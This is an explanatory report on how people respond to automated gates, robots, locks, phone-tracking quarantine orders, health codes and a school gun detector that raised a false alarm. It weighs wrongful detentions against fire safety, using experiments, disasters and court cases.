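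*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which people were much less cautious. Each participant first followed a guide robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled there before finding the right one. While the participant was in the meeting room with the door shut, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. They could still leave the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost minutes earlier.

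The team then tested a few more people with robots that performed worse. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave by the door they had come in through. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency.

The Florida students rated the robot lower when it contradicted what they could see, while the people in the smoke overlooked mistakes they had seen their robot make. These findings are compatible. The students had time to look, a form to fill in and no need to leave. The evacuees had to move at once, and a robot built to guide people out might well know of an exit they didn't. Its earlier errors in finding a meeting room may have seemed irrelevant. An official checking a face match at a desk is in a different situation again, but automation bias can set in there too, without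 smoke or hurry.

### Newer experiments on obedience

Recent work has looked for robot features that make people comply. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested whether people comply more with a taller robot, as they tend to with taller people. They told 44 students that an experiment was over and left each one waiting for course credit. A robotic side table then rolled in with a tablet, which invited the student to answer 300 questions as a volunteer. A researcher steered the table with a games controller. Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for a table 95 centimetres high and 80.6 for one 132 centimetres high, and they felt more discomfort with the taller one.

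The result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two tables did about equally well at getting students to pick up the tablet, but the short one kept them using it for longer. A K5 patrol robot is taller than either table, so a designer who wanted cooperation might try a smaller machine. But a guard company may want its robots to deter thieves, and a large machine may do that better because it makes people uncomfortable. Faber and colleagues did not test this.

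The psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni found that people preferred AI agents with a more human manner but were more likely to obey those that sounded robotic, according to Georgia Tech. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that people lose trust in a friendlier robot more quickly after it makes a mistake. A plain manner may therefore be the safer choice for a checkpoint robot, which will sooner or later refuse someone with a valid badge.

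Experiments on a robot's rank have produced the most contradictory results. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot when they believed it had more authority than the experimenter. In another experiment, participants tended to go along with a robot supervisor even when it was wrong. But Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had the same robot advise people who were revising their answers to a problem, and it was more persuasive when presented as a peer than as an authority figure. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson attributed this to legitimacy, because people follow an authority if they accept that it is entitled to its position, and many do not accept that a robot is.

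Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also approach the problem through legitimacy in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, which reports three studies of people working with artificial agents in assigned roles. If legitimacy is the main reason people obey, they should obey a robot with a police badge painted on it and an officer nearby more than the same robot alone in a car park.

Chang, Rea and colleagues, in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, want a robot to seem worthy of obedience because of its own apparent capabilities, not because of authority given to it by a person or organisation. This could save lives in an evacuation, but it would be troubling at a shop door, because a customer who obeys the robot only because it seems authoritative has no reason to ask whether anyone had the right to stop her.

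Some designers rely on obstruction instead of obedience. McClurg asked university men to play a school attacker in virtual reality for five minutes while robots tried to get in their way. Players shot an average of 35.2 simulated people without a robot and 18.8 when a robot drove at them using lights, a siren and smoke, a fall of about 47%. Most of the reduction came from the smoke, and adding only lights and a siren to an approaching robot made no reliable difference. The simulated robots had perfect sensors and always knew who the attacker was. In a real school, a false alert could send a robot to drive at an innocent pupil and release smoke.

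### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things under the name of trust. Gallimore and colleagues recorded opinions about a robot that was dealing with somebody else. Agrawal and Williams counted people who changed direction, and Faber and colleagues counted answers on a questionnaire. A person can dislike a robot and think it incompetent, yet still walk 30 metres to avoid arguing with it. People watching a video may also say they would rely on a robot that would frighten them in a corridor.

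People obeyed the robots most when the instruction was easy to follow or seemed to be for their own good, as in the experiments at the exit and in the smoke. They obeyed less when the robots imposed boredom or punishment. This pattern fits most of the results, but it could be a coincidence because there were so few experiments and the robots varied so much.

Students in a laboratory know that a researcher has arranged the situation, so when they follow a robot's instructions they may be cooperating with the university rather than obeying the robot. Cormier and colleagues ran into this problem, and Agrawal and Williams avoided recruiting participants because of it. Students are also young, used to new gadgets and often working for course credit. They are still useful subjects, but a 60-year-old shopper who has never seen a robot may behave quite differently, and so may someone with reason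 to fear the police.

Above all, the robots had no real power to detain anyone, and ethics committees rightly insist on that. Laboratory participants can normally leave without penalty, and the PR2 kept its base still and stopped moving its arms if anyone came close. Gallimore and colleagues note that it would be difficult to get approval for a live experiment with a robot able to harm people. Experimenters can therefore study requests and mild pressure, but they can hardly make participants believe they will be arrested if they walk away.

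A claim for false imprisonment may depend on whether the person believed they were free to leave, and an obedience rate is a poor measure of that belief. It would include both the 58 people who took the other exit in the two versions of the PR2 experiment and a customer who waits beside a robot for fear of arrest. Distinguishing these cases requires asking people whether they thought they could leave, and why.

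The experiments also stop too early. The video ends when the man with the badge retreats, so it doesn't show whether he found a human guard, how long the mistake took to correct or whether he lost his job over it. *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) discusses fairness, which strongly affects how the public responds to human authority. People whom a machine has wrongly refused in front of colleagues could describe how fair it seemed to them. Employers could collect some of the missing evidence without running an experiment. Badge gates already refuse people by mistake, and a building manager could record how long each person waits, whether they try to leave and who lets them through.

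## Exit gates and electronic locks when a building is on fire

In some supermarkets, a customer who has paid at a self-service till must scan the receipt to open the exit gate. The gate checks only that the barcode is valid, not who the customer is or what is in the bag. It therefore opens for a thief who pays for one item and hides another, but not for a customer who paid for everything and didn't take a receipt.

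Some chains don't require customers to scan a receipt to leave. According to Retail Gazette's *As shoplifting soars, will self-checkout barriers become the norm?*, gates at the British chain Morrisons open automatically when the system registers a payment. Customers don't have to find their receipts, but a thief can still pay for one cheap item, such as a banana, and leave with stolen goods.

Shops install the gates because self-service tills make theft easier. *Aldi updates select stores with new security tech*, an Australian news report, says that retailers lose 3 to 4% after introducing self-checkout, compared with 1% with traditional cashiers.

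### Customers held at the gate

Sainsbury's, another British chain, began a trial of receipt-scanning exit barriers in December 2022 and had extended it to more stores by May 2023, according to Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury’s customers slam latest security barrier rollout requiring shoppers to scan receipts* (2023). Customers objected to being treated as suspects, and one quoted in The Independent's *Shoppers rage against supermarket’s scan-receipt-to-exit policy* accused the company of holding people hostage. Sainsbury's replied that such barriers were not new. The Manc, a Manchester news site, reported that the barriers keep a customer in until someone contacts a store assistant, and quoted a customer who had been "locked in" for not getting a receipt.

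Shoppers with a receipt can still get stuck at an exit gate. The Isle of Wight County Press quoted a Lidl customer who had paid and kept the receipt, but set off an alarm at a locked barrier because nobody had explained that the receipt needed scanning. During a trial at an Aldi store in Melbourne, the scanner repeatedly failed and a line of shoppers could not leave.

Several supermarket chains in the Czech Republic also use exit gates. According to Centrum.cz's *Obchody v Česku vyhlásily válku podvodům u samoobslužných pokladen*, Kaufland and Penny had them in 2024 and Lidl had them in February 2026, while Coop has them only in some of its larger town stores. A customer there may scan a valid receipt and still have to wait while an employee checks the shopping.

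A customer stopped at an exit gate for lack of a receipt is normally delayed a few minutes and embarrassed. The shop may have trouble justifying even that, since a missing receipt is weak evidence for using a shopkeeper's power to detain. In a fire, whether the customer can get out depends on whether the installer connected the gate to the building's alarm and whether the gate opens when the power fails. Customers cannot see either of these things, and retailers have mostly responded to complaints by talking about theft.

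### The Ycuá Bolaños supermarket

Survivors of two South American fires said that guards had enforced a similar rule by hand. On 1 August 2004, fire broke out in the Ycuá Bolaños supermarket in Asunción, Paraguay, with more than 800 people inside. *PARAGUAY* (2009), from the news agency Inter Press Service, gives 401 dead, of whom 327 died in the fire and the rest later of their injuries, though other counts differ.

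*Más allá de la tragedia, ¿dónde está la responsabilidad?* (Galeano and Ramírez, 2004) gives the prosecutors' account of how the fire started and spread. Grease and soot caught fire in a bend of the grill's chimney, above the food court's false ceiling. The heat spread to the roof insulation, which burned slowly and filled the space above the ceiling with hot gas. When pieces of the ceiling fell, air rushed in and the fire spread violently in several directions.

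Survivors testified that the owners had ordered the exits locked so that nobody could leave without paying. Notife's *UN GUARDIA ADMITE QUE ORDENARON CERRAR LAS PUERTAS DEL SÚPER* reports that, according to a police spokesman, a guard named Ismael Alcaraz told interrogators about a radio message ordering the doors shut but did not say who sent it. The management denied giving any such order.

*Derechos humanos en Paraguay 2008* (2008), the annual report of the Paraguayan human rights coalition Codehupy, records that in December 2006 the trial judges said nobody had proved the owners ordered the doors closed, and favoured sentences of only five years. Victims' families interrupted the reading of the judgment in protest, and a new court later retried the case. In February 2008 that court sentenced the owner, Juan Pío Paiva, to 12 years in prison, his son to 10, a guard to five and a shareholder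 to two and a half. Its president, Germán Torres, nevertheless called the argument about the doors "anecdotal", because the court had judged the defendants' failure to meet the legal requirements for opening a shop.

An appeal court threw out the convictions that September, partly because the closing of the doors had not been proved. In August 2009 the Supreme Court upheld the sentences from the 2008 trial. The owners therefore went to prison under a judgment whose presiding judge had set aside the question of whether the doors were closed. Because the closure is disputed, there is no agreed figure for its length.

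The building would have been dangerous even with every door open. The court that tried its architect found that it had no emergency exits, or at best too few exits for the number of customers inside. The judges did not count the suppliers' gates as exits because customers did not know about them. According to Galeano and Ramírez, the city had not inspected the building since it opened. Locked doors would have increased the death toll, but nobody can say by how much.

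### The Kiss nightclub

On 27 January 2013, a band playing at the Kiss nightclub in Santa Maria, in southern Brazil, lit a firework on stage and set fire to the acoustic foam on the ceiling. The fire killed 242 people, most of whom died from breathing smoke that contained cyanide. The club had one way in and out. Customers ran up a bill and had to pay it before they left.

Prosecutors accused the two owners of having given the guards a standing order to stop anyone from leaving without paying. Survivors said that guards at the door held people back at first, apparently unaware of the fire, and then let them out. Guido Pedroso de Melo, a colonel in the state fire department, also said he had information that guards had trapped people inside. Accounts differ on how long the delay lasted, but it was probably short.

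As in Asunción, the guards' conduct was only part of the problem. Police found that the club held at least 864 people, more than its permitted capacity, and that metal rails had obstructed the way out. The electricity failed, and rescuers removed at least 180 bodies from the bathrooms, which some people may have mistaken for an exit. A jury convicted the two owners and two band members in 2021. An appeal court annulled the verdict over jury selection, and Brazil's Supreme Federal Court restored it in 2024.

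The guard at an exit may be among the last to learn of a fire. At the Kiss nightclub, the fire started by the stage, and the guards at the street door saw a rush of customers who had not paid. A gate with no connection to a fire alarm would enforce the payment rule just as the guards did. Even a connected gate might have stayed shut in Asunción, because the smoke detectors there did not work.

### Locks that release and doors that wait

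An electronic lock is called fail-safe if it unlocks when it loses power and fail-secure if it stays locked. The usual fail-safe type is a magnetic lock, in which an electromagnet on the frame holds a steel plate on the door for as long as current flows. A backup battery can keep the magnet on during a power cut, so the door stays locked.

A fail-secure lock stays locked when the power fails, but it need not trap anyone. On many office doors, the inside handle still draws back the latch mechanically, even though the outside stays locked. People are in danger when they need electricity, a badge or an employee's help to get out.

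The law in many countries forbids locks that trap people on escape routes. In the United States, federal workplace safety regulation 29 CFR 1910.36 requires that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge. It also bans any device that could restrict emergency use of the exit if the device fails. In England and Wales, article 14 of the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 forbids locking an emergency door in a way that stops people from opening it easily and immediately. The government's building guidance, Approved Document B, recommends that electric locks on escape routes release when the fire alarm operates, the power or the system fails, or someone uses a manual release at the door.

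The International Building Code, a model code that American states and cities adopt with their own changes, has rules for electric locks. In one arrangement in the 2024 edition, a sensor unlocks the door as a person approaches from the inside. The door must also unlock if the sensor loses power or if the fire alarm or sprinklers operate. A button within five feet of the door must cut power to the lock directly for at least 30 seconds. Because the button's signal doesn't pass through the access control system, a software crash can't stop it from unlocking the door.

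The code also allows delayed exit doors, a compromise with shops and others that worry about theft. When someone pushes on the door to leave, an alarm sounds within three seconds and an irreversible countdown begins. The door must open within 15 seconds, or 30 if the local building official agrees, which gives a guard time to walk over and see who is leaving. A fire alarm, sprinkler activation or power failure removes the delay at once. The building must have sprinklers or an approved fire detection system throughout, and a sign on the door must explain the delay.

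Shops may use delayed exit doors, but the code excludes nightclubs and most other places of assembly, where a crowd could crush the people at the front during a 15-second delay. The European standard for such doors, EN 13637, also allows a delay of 15 seconds, or up to three minutes where staff supervise the door from a control point.

A receipt gate that stays shut until a shop assistant releases it has no time limit, so it could not qualify as a delayed exit door. The International Building Code has separate rules for turnstiles and similar devices on a required exit route. These devices must move freely when the power fails, and an employee in the area must be able to release them. Recent editions also require the fire alarm or sprinklers to release security turnstiles that have a physical barrier. A shop can avoid much of the problem by keeping an ordinary emergency exit with a push bar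 and an alarm beside the gate. Impatient customers and thieves could also leave through this exit, but they would set off the alarm.

### When electronic doors have failed people

There are few well-documented cases of an electronic lock alone trapping people in a burning building, though two South Korean disasters come close. The rules may be working, or investigators may not isolate the lock's role when a fire has many causes.

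In February 2003 an arsonist set fire to an underground train in Daegu, and a second train pulled in beside it. The second train's driver took the control key when he fled, which cut the power to the doors and left them shut, so they were in effect fail-secure. The fire killed 192 people, and investigators concluded that 79 of them had been trapped in the second train. A manual release is little use to passengers who don't know how to find or work it in the dark.

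In June 2024 a fire at the Aricell lithium battery factory in Hwaseong killed 23 people, most of them agency workers. Police reported that some doors on the escape route opened towards the people escaping, and that doors that should always have been free to open had security devices on them. The company had also not trained the workers to escape. A lock that releases for a staff card lets only authorised people out, and temporary workers and visitors are the least likely to have the right card.

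A cyberattack on the Seehotel Jägerwirt in Austria only stopped the hotel from programming new key cards, according to its manager. Guests could open their doors from the inside throughout, as with any properly designed hotel lock. The manager was correcting widespread news reports from January 2017 that hackers had locked guests in their rooms and demanded a ransom.

### Opening first and checking afterwards

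Hospitals face a similar choice over patients' records. A nurse normally has access only to the records of patients in her care. If an unconscious man arrives in the emergency department and she has no permission to see his record, a strict system could prevent her from seeing that he has a life-threatening allergy.

Most electronic record systems have an emergency override called "break the glass", after the glass panel on a fire alarm. Usually the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026). The paper proposes a health card that patients would carry. A clinician who scanned its code would see a clearly labelled override option, for use when a patient could not consent.

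Clinicians can come to use an override for ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study of a system with 100,000 patient records. About 45% of the system's users had authorised themselves to open records, and about half of the records had been opened this way. Half of the patients are unlikely to have been emergencies, so the ordinary permissions probably did not match the way staff moved between wards and covered for one another.

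The review then becomes the weak point, because spending ten minutes on each of 50,000 records would take more than 8,000 hours. Software can flag staff whose use of records differs from that of similar colleagues, but it will miss snooping if everyone on the ward does it. Still, the heavy use is evidence against refusing all those requests, which would have forced staff to treat many patients without their records or waste time looking for someone with permission.

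A shop could treat its exit in the same way. The gate would open for a customer without a receipt, a camera would record it, and an employee could compare the footage with the till records later. The check would be weaker than in a hospital, because the hospital knows which employee overrode the rule, whereas the shop has only a picture of a stranger. But the shop also has less at stake, because losing a bag of groceries does less harm than an employee reading a diagnosis out of curiosity, which the hospital can't undo.

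### When it is worth holding someone

The choice can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that the person at the gate is unauthorised, which in a shop means a thief. Let *L* be the cost of letting a thief go and *H* the cost of holding an honest customer. *D* is the expected cost of the danger to whoever is held, honest or not. The gate should hold the person only if

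*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *D*.

The left side is the expected loss from opening the gate, and the right side is the expected loss from keeping it shut. If *L* is 100, *H* is 20 and there is no danger (*D* is 0), the gate should hold anyone whose chance of being a thief is above 20/120, or about 0.17.

Now suppose there may be a fire, and *D* is 10,000. The left side can never exceed 100, even if *p* is 1, so the gate should open for everyone, including a man whom three witnesses saw hiding razor blades in his coat. The gate should hold someone only if *p* is above (*H* + *D*)/(*L* + *H*). That threshold is 0.58 when *D* is 50 and reaches 1 when *D* is 100, at which point the gate should hold no one.

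Perfect identification of thieves would end wrongful stops on an ordinary day, but it would not make the gate any safer in a fire, because *D* is the same for thieves as for everyone else. A shop that wants a safer gate should therefore spend money on the release mechanism before face recognition.

The gate's operator also has to estimate *D*, and a gate that is not connected to an alarm works as if *D* were zero. The guards at Kiss seem to have made the same mistake until they learned of the fire. The manual release beside a door avoids this problem by letting the person who can smell smoke decide.

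The formula is also useful when there is no fire. If 1 in 20 customers who fail to scan a receipt is stealing, *p* is 0.05, well below 0.17, and the gate should open. Gates also deter people who would otherwise steal, and a retailer could fairly argue that this benefit belongs in *L*. If deterrence raised *L* to 400, the threshold would fall to just under 0.05, and holding the customer would be barely worthwhile. Retailers are in the best position to measure *p*, by counting how many of the customers they stop have unpaid goods. Even when the formula favours holding a customer, it does not give the shop the legal right to do so.

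The rule is harder to apply in prisons and dementia wards than in shops. Opening the doors of a prison could put other people in danger, so *L* may be as large as *D*. Prison staff can reduce *D* by moving prisoners away from the smoke into another secure part of the building. On a dementia ward, a patient who wanders out may be run over, so the same person faces both the danger of release and the danger of being held. The International Building Code allows locked exits on such wards, but staff must be able to unlock them, and the locks must generally release on a fire alarm or a loss of power.

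### False alarms

If a fire alarm opens the gates, a thief can set off the alarm and walk out with a full trolley. Some thieves will certainly do this. To apply the formula, suppose that a person held in a real fire has a 1 in 10 chance of dying, and that the cost of a death is $10 million, less than American government agencies now use to assess safety rules. If only 1 alarm in 100 is real, *D* is still $10,000. With *L* at $100, holding someone who is certainly a thief would make sense only if fewer than 1 alarm in 10,000 were real.

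A shop can do a lot about false alarms without locking anyone in. It can fit each alarm point with a clear cover that sounds an alert when lifted, and point a camera at it. It can also give each exit its own manual release, so that using one opens only that door and an employee can go to it. Thieves can also open a magnetic lock by cutting its power. A stockroom can instead use a fail-secure lock, which stays locked from the outside when the power is cut but lets staff leave by turning the inside handle.

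The more serious worry is that a fire alarm can send people toward a gunman. In 1998 two boys set off the fire alarm at their school near Jonesboro, Arkansas, and shot at pupils and teachers as they came outside, killing five. In the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the gunman's shots set off the alarm, and some pupils left their classrooms because of it. Locking everyone in would protect them from a gunman outside but could kill them in a fire. The International Building Code lets schools lock classroom doors against an intruder in the corridor, provided people inside can still open them without a key.

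## Confinement by phone data: Israel's quarantine orders and China's health codes

In 2020 Israel's Health Ministry sent text messages ordering hundreds of thousands of people to stay at home because their phones had apparently been near someone with Covid-19. Anyone who ignored the order risked a heavy fine or even jail, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*. The threat of punishment can confine people even when their doors are unlocked, as the UK Supreme Court held of the curfew in *Jalloh*.

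The location data came from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, which normally works against terrorism and espionage. *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (Cahane, 2021) describes press reports that the agency had spent nearly two decades building a database of phone metadata, known as "the Tool". Metadata covers where a phone was and which numbers it called, but not what anyone said. The agency traced Covid contacts from 17 March to 8 June 2020, and again from 1 July as infections rose.

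### From phone record to order

*הפעלת יכולות טכנולוגיות של שירות הביטחון הכללי* (2020), an audit by Israel's State Comptroller, describes how the contact-tracing scheme worked. The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet a file of new patients, with their names, identity numbers, phone numbers and dates of diagnosis. A largely automated search traced each patient's phone over the previous 10 to 14 days and looked for other phones nearby, to find anyone who had spent about 15 minutes within two metres of the patient. The Shin Bet returned a spreadsheet of these contacts, with the time of each person's last exposure and the date their isolation should end, and the ministry texted the contacts.

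This was a one-to-many identification, but of phones. It assumed that the registered user was carrying the phone at the time.

Shin Bet staff did not contact the public or enforce the orders. Israel's Ministry of Health gave the police a list of people who had to isolate. The ministry's operating procedure, *נוהל ליישום חוק הסמכת שירות הביטחון הכללי לסייע במאמץ הלאומי לצמצום התפשטות* (2020), required officials to wait at least 24 hours before listing someone who had not registered, so that the person could object. By late September 2020 the ministry had successfully sent 850,000 messages in the second round alone.

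### Where the errors came from

The search could not reliably tell whether two people had been within two metres of each other. A cellular tracing expert quoted by Michigan Public (2020) put the accuracy of phone location at 5 to 6 metres outdoors and 10 to 20 metres indoors. An error of that size can make neighbours on different floors appear to be in the same room, or a woman on her balcony appear to be next to a patient on the pavement below. Privacy International's *Israel* gives the example of a food delivery in which a closed door separates the two people. At a meeting on 11 March 2020, before the scheme began, health officials said that imprecise data about people who had not really been near a patient would not help them.

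Other errors began with a wrong phone number in the patient's file, and more precise location data would not have corrected them. Between July and September, 23% of the patient records that the ministry sent to the Shin Bet had no phone number. Some had the number of a relative, doctor or care home manager, because laboratories had asked where to send the result, not which phone the patient carried. The ministry's first report to parliament under the new law, *דיווח לפי חוק הסמכת שירות הביטחון הכללי לסייע במאמץ הלאומי לצמצום התפשטות* (Agmon, 2020), records about 44 cancelled orders that seem to have arisen because a patient's file contained the number of the manager of the institution where he was staying. In another case, described in Israel Hayom's *Some rabbis are not cooperating with health directives* (2020), the authorities traced the phone of a healthy person who had the same name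 as a carrier. Cahane also cites complaints from people who had only talked to a patient by phone.

### The appeal line

According to Privacy International, thousands of people received quarantine orders in the spring of 2020 with no right of appeal. The July legislation created that right. The ministry's first procedure gave it up to three days to answer an appeal, and according to Cahane, the fuller law passed later that month cut this to 24 hours. People who called to appeal had to isolate while they waited.

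Operators could confirm that a message was genuine and ask about the circumstances of the encounter. They could release a caller from quarantine who declared that both people had worn masks and stayed two metres apart. They could not check the location themselves. Callers had to dispute an encounter that the Shin Bet had inferred by a secret method, with a patient whom the ministry would not identify. If a caller denied any contact, the ministry could ask the Shin Bet to look again. The ministry passed on only 528 appeals between 1 July and 19 August.

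In the first week of July the ministry notified 70,949 people, and its phone lines could not handle the calls. Agmon reports longer waits than expected and dropped calls, but gives no average waiting time. She counts 2,741 direct requests to the second-line team, which dealt with harder cases. Staff entered only the 1,127 most urgent cases into the system. By the time of the report, they had released 694 people and refused 75, and 389 cases were still open.

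The ministry brought in soldiers to answer calls and suspended most reminder texts. If people had not responded, it waited three days before adding them to the police list, which gave them longer to get through. Even so, Israel National News later reported that the soldiers' call centre was answering a smaller share of calls because new troops had rotated in and needed training.

### How many orders were wrong

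About a third of the people notified in that first week appealed, and the ministry approved 54% of the appeals, releasing close to 12,000 people. From 1 July to 26 August, it accepted about 62% of appeals, rejected 13% and closed the rest for various reasons, according to *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission* (2020), a report by Israel's State Comptroller.

These figures do not mean that 54% or 62% of all orders were wrong, because the people who appealed were not a random sample. The 12,000 people released were 17% of those notified in the first week, and about 69% of those notified did not appeal. If *q* is the share of those silent recipients whose orders were also wrong, the overall share is about

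0.17 + 0.69*q*.

The share of orders that were wrong is 17% if every unappealed order was right and 86% if every one was wrong. It is 54% only if unappealed orders were wrong as often as appealed ones. Someone who had spent the day alone at home had a strong reason to call, which suggests the share is lower than 54%. But others could not get through, or could not remember where they had been at the hour in question.

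A successful appeal did not prove a location error either. Shin Bet officials told the comptroller that nearly all successful appeals rested on the caller's word that they had followed the distancing rules. The service's deputy head complained that many people were getting out of quarantine without supporting data. Some callers may have lied. The 17% is therefore a minimum for the share of orders that the ministry withdrew, but not for the share based on false locations.

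Infection figures are also a poor measure of error. By 3 August 2020 the Shin Bet had identified 499,577 contacts, of whom 3.5% had the virus. Some of the other 96.5% were genuine contacts, since many people who sit near a carrier do not catch it. If 7% of genuine contacts outside the home later tested positive, and almost none of the wrongly located people did, a rate of 3.5% would mean that half the contacts were genuine. If 14% of genuine contacts tested positive, the same figure would mean that only a quarter were genuine.

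In July and August, about 24% of the contacts that health investigators found by interviewing patients had the virus, a much higher share than among those the Shin Bet identified. Part of the gap arises because the investigators counted family members and the Shin Bet did not, but the comptroller concluded that this could not explain all of it.

### The case for speed

A contact who waits several days for a careful investigation may infect other people. According to the comptroller's audit of the interviews, isolating a patient's contacts is most effective within 24 to 48 hours of the positive result. In a sample of 76 interviews from the Jerusalem district, about 64% began more than four days after the result. The Shin Bet, by contrast, could trace the contacts of some 900 patients in about eight hours, and the ministry took a median of five hours to send a text after receiving the Shin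 Bet's list.

Much of the benefit of this speed was lost because the search could not start without a test result, which Shin Bet staff said took three and a half days on average to arrive.

The scheme found many infected people. Almost 30% of confirmed patients were among the contacts it had traced, and the Shin Bet put the share at 40 to 60% for patients who had not caught the virus from their families. The ministry argued in April 2020 that without tracking it would miss at least a third of the people who would become infectious. By December, surveillance alone accounted for only 7% of detections, according to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News. The 7% excludes cases that interviewers also found.

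Officials said that tracking had saved many lives, but finding a patient does not necessarily prevent an infection. Some of the patients it found were probably isolating or ill before the text message arrived. Cahane notes that Israel's privacy regulator saw no correlation between other countries' use of such technology and the spread of the virus.

The comptroller recommended combining the location data with interviews. This need not have caused much delay, because the ministry could have sent the text at once and had an investigator call the next day. The comptroller also asked the ministry to reword the message, which told people they had been near a patient when the ministry had only estimated where two phones had been.

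### The Supreme Court's limits

The Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that tracking could continue only under a law passed by parliament, which led to the July legislation. On 1 March 2021, the court voted six to one to end the unlimited use of tracking. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) explains that the court left the law standing but limited when the government could use it and required clear criteria. In practice, this limited tracking mainly to patients who did not cooperate with an interview. Justice Isaac Amit observed that no other Western democracy had used its secret service against the pandemic, Michigan Public (2021) reported. The deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, called the ruling "a crime against the health of Israeli citizens".

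Israel's government resumed phone tracking in November 2021 for the Omicron variant. Rights groups petitioned the court again, according to Israel Hayom's *Rights groups petition Supreme Court over omicron phone tracking* (2021), and the comptroller objected that the earlier scheme had sent many people into isolation unnecessarily. The government let the measure lapse within days.

### A code at every door

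In China, people carried a coloured health code on their phones and showed or scanned it at the entrances to stations, shops, housing compounds and hospitals. A green code generally let them in, while a red one meant quarantine. Local governments ran their own versions, using data such as travel, contacts and test results.

A red code was harder to ignore than an Israeli quarantine text, because guards all over a city would turn away anyone whose code was red. The health code system also made everyone depend on the same software. When the app in Xi'an, a city of 13 million, crashed in December 2021 and again in January 2022, residents could not show their codes.

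On the evening of 1 January 2022, during a lockdown in Xi'an, a woman eight months pregnant had abdominal pain. She could not reach the emergency line and got to Gaoxin Hospital after contacting the police, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2022). The hospital refused to admit her because her Covid test had expired. South China Morning Post's *Xian hospital staff punished after pregnant woman refused entry* says the test was four hours out of date and she waited two hours, while MPR News' *Xi'an reacts to COVID lockdowns with outrage and humor* (2022) says the test was two hours out of date. A video showed her sitting outside, bleeding. She lost the baby, though the press accounts do not establish whether prompt treatment would have saved it.

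The Israeli orders often rested on a wrong inference about where someone had been. At Gaoxin Hospital, the staff knew the date of the patient's test and applied the rule correctly, so better data would not have helped. They needed permission to break the rule in an emergency, like the override that lets hospital staff open restricted patient records. They could have treated her in an isolation room while they tested her again.

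The city suspended the hospital's general manager and dismissed two department heads. It also banned hospitals from turning patients away for lack of a negative test from the previous 48 hours, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese vice premier deeply ashamed over woman losing baby*. Changing the rule was more useful than punishing the staff, because a guard who expects to be punished for admitting an infected patient has a strong reason to refuse anyone who might be infected.

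### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze customers' withdrawals. Depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, and in June many of them found that their health codes had turned red. Some told reporters that the authorities held them under guard until they agreed to go home.

Zhengzhou's Communist Party discipline commission found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authority. Of these, 446 had scanned a code at a venue in the city. The other 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned copies of its venue codes that others had sent them. The commission disciplined five officials and removed the most senior, Feng Xianbin, from his posts.

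The officials misused the codes deliberately, so more accurate contact tracing or an exception for emergencies would not have stopped them. An appeal to the same office would probably have failed too, and in Zhengzhou the investigation began only after a public outcry. A safer system would record who changed each code and on what medical evidence, and would let an outside body inspect the record and reverse the change.

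On 7 December 2022 the Chinese government stopped requiring health codes at most places, with exceptions including hospitals, schools and care homes. The following week it shut down a separate national app that recorded people's travel, and in February 2023 Guangdong province began closing its own health code service.

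## The school gun detector at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at 16-year-old Taki Allen and handcuffed him outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Gun detection software had mistaken his bag of crisps for a firearm. Staff had recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

The Virginia company Omnilert makes the software, Omnilert Gun Detect. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) reported that the county's school board had approved a $2.66 million contract for it, running to May 2027. By the spring of 2024, the software covered every school in the county.

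### How an alert reaches the police

Omnilert works with the schools' existing security cameras, which number over 7,000 according to the school system and 9,500 according to Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The software searches the images for people and the objects around them, and raises an alert when an object looks enough like a gun. It isn't looking for any particular person, so it performs neither verification nor identification.

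Two groups then check the alert. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image first, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. If they think it shows a gun, they forward it with a short video and the camera's location. Staff in the school system's Department of School Safety then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it, after which nobody should do anything more.

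Other people receive the alert at the same time. Administrators get alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The Kenwood alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Under the procedure, neither the software nor the school's principal had authority to send for the police.

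### The evening of 20 October

The school system published most of the timeline. The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* describes the lawsuit in detail.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police sergeant who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
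| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Allen and his friends were waiting for a lift home from football practice. According to their complaint, the alert had a 90% confidence rating. When the three reviewers cancelled the alert, the system automatically notified everyone who had received it.

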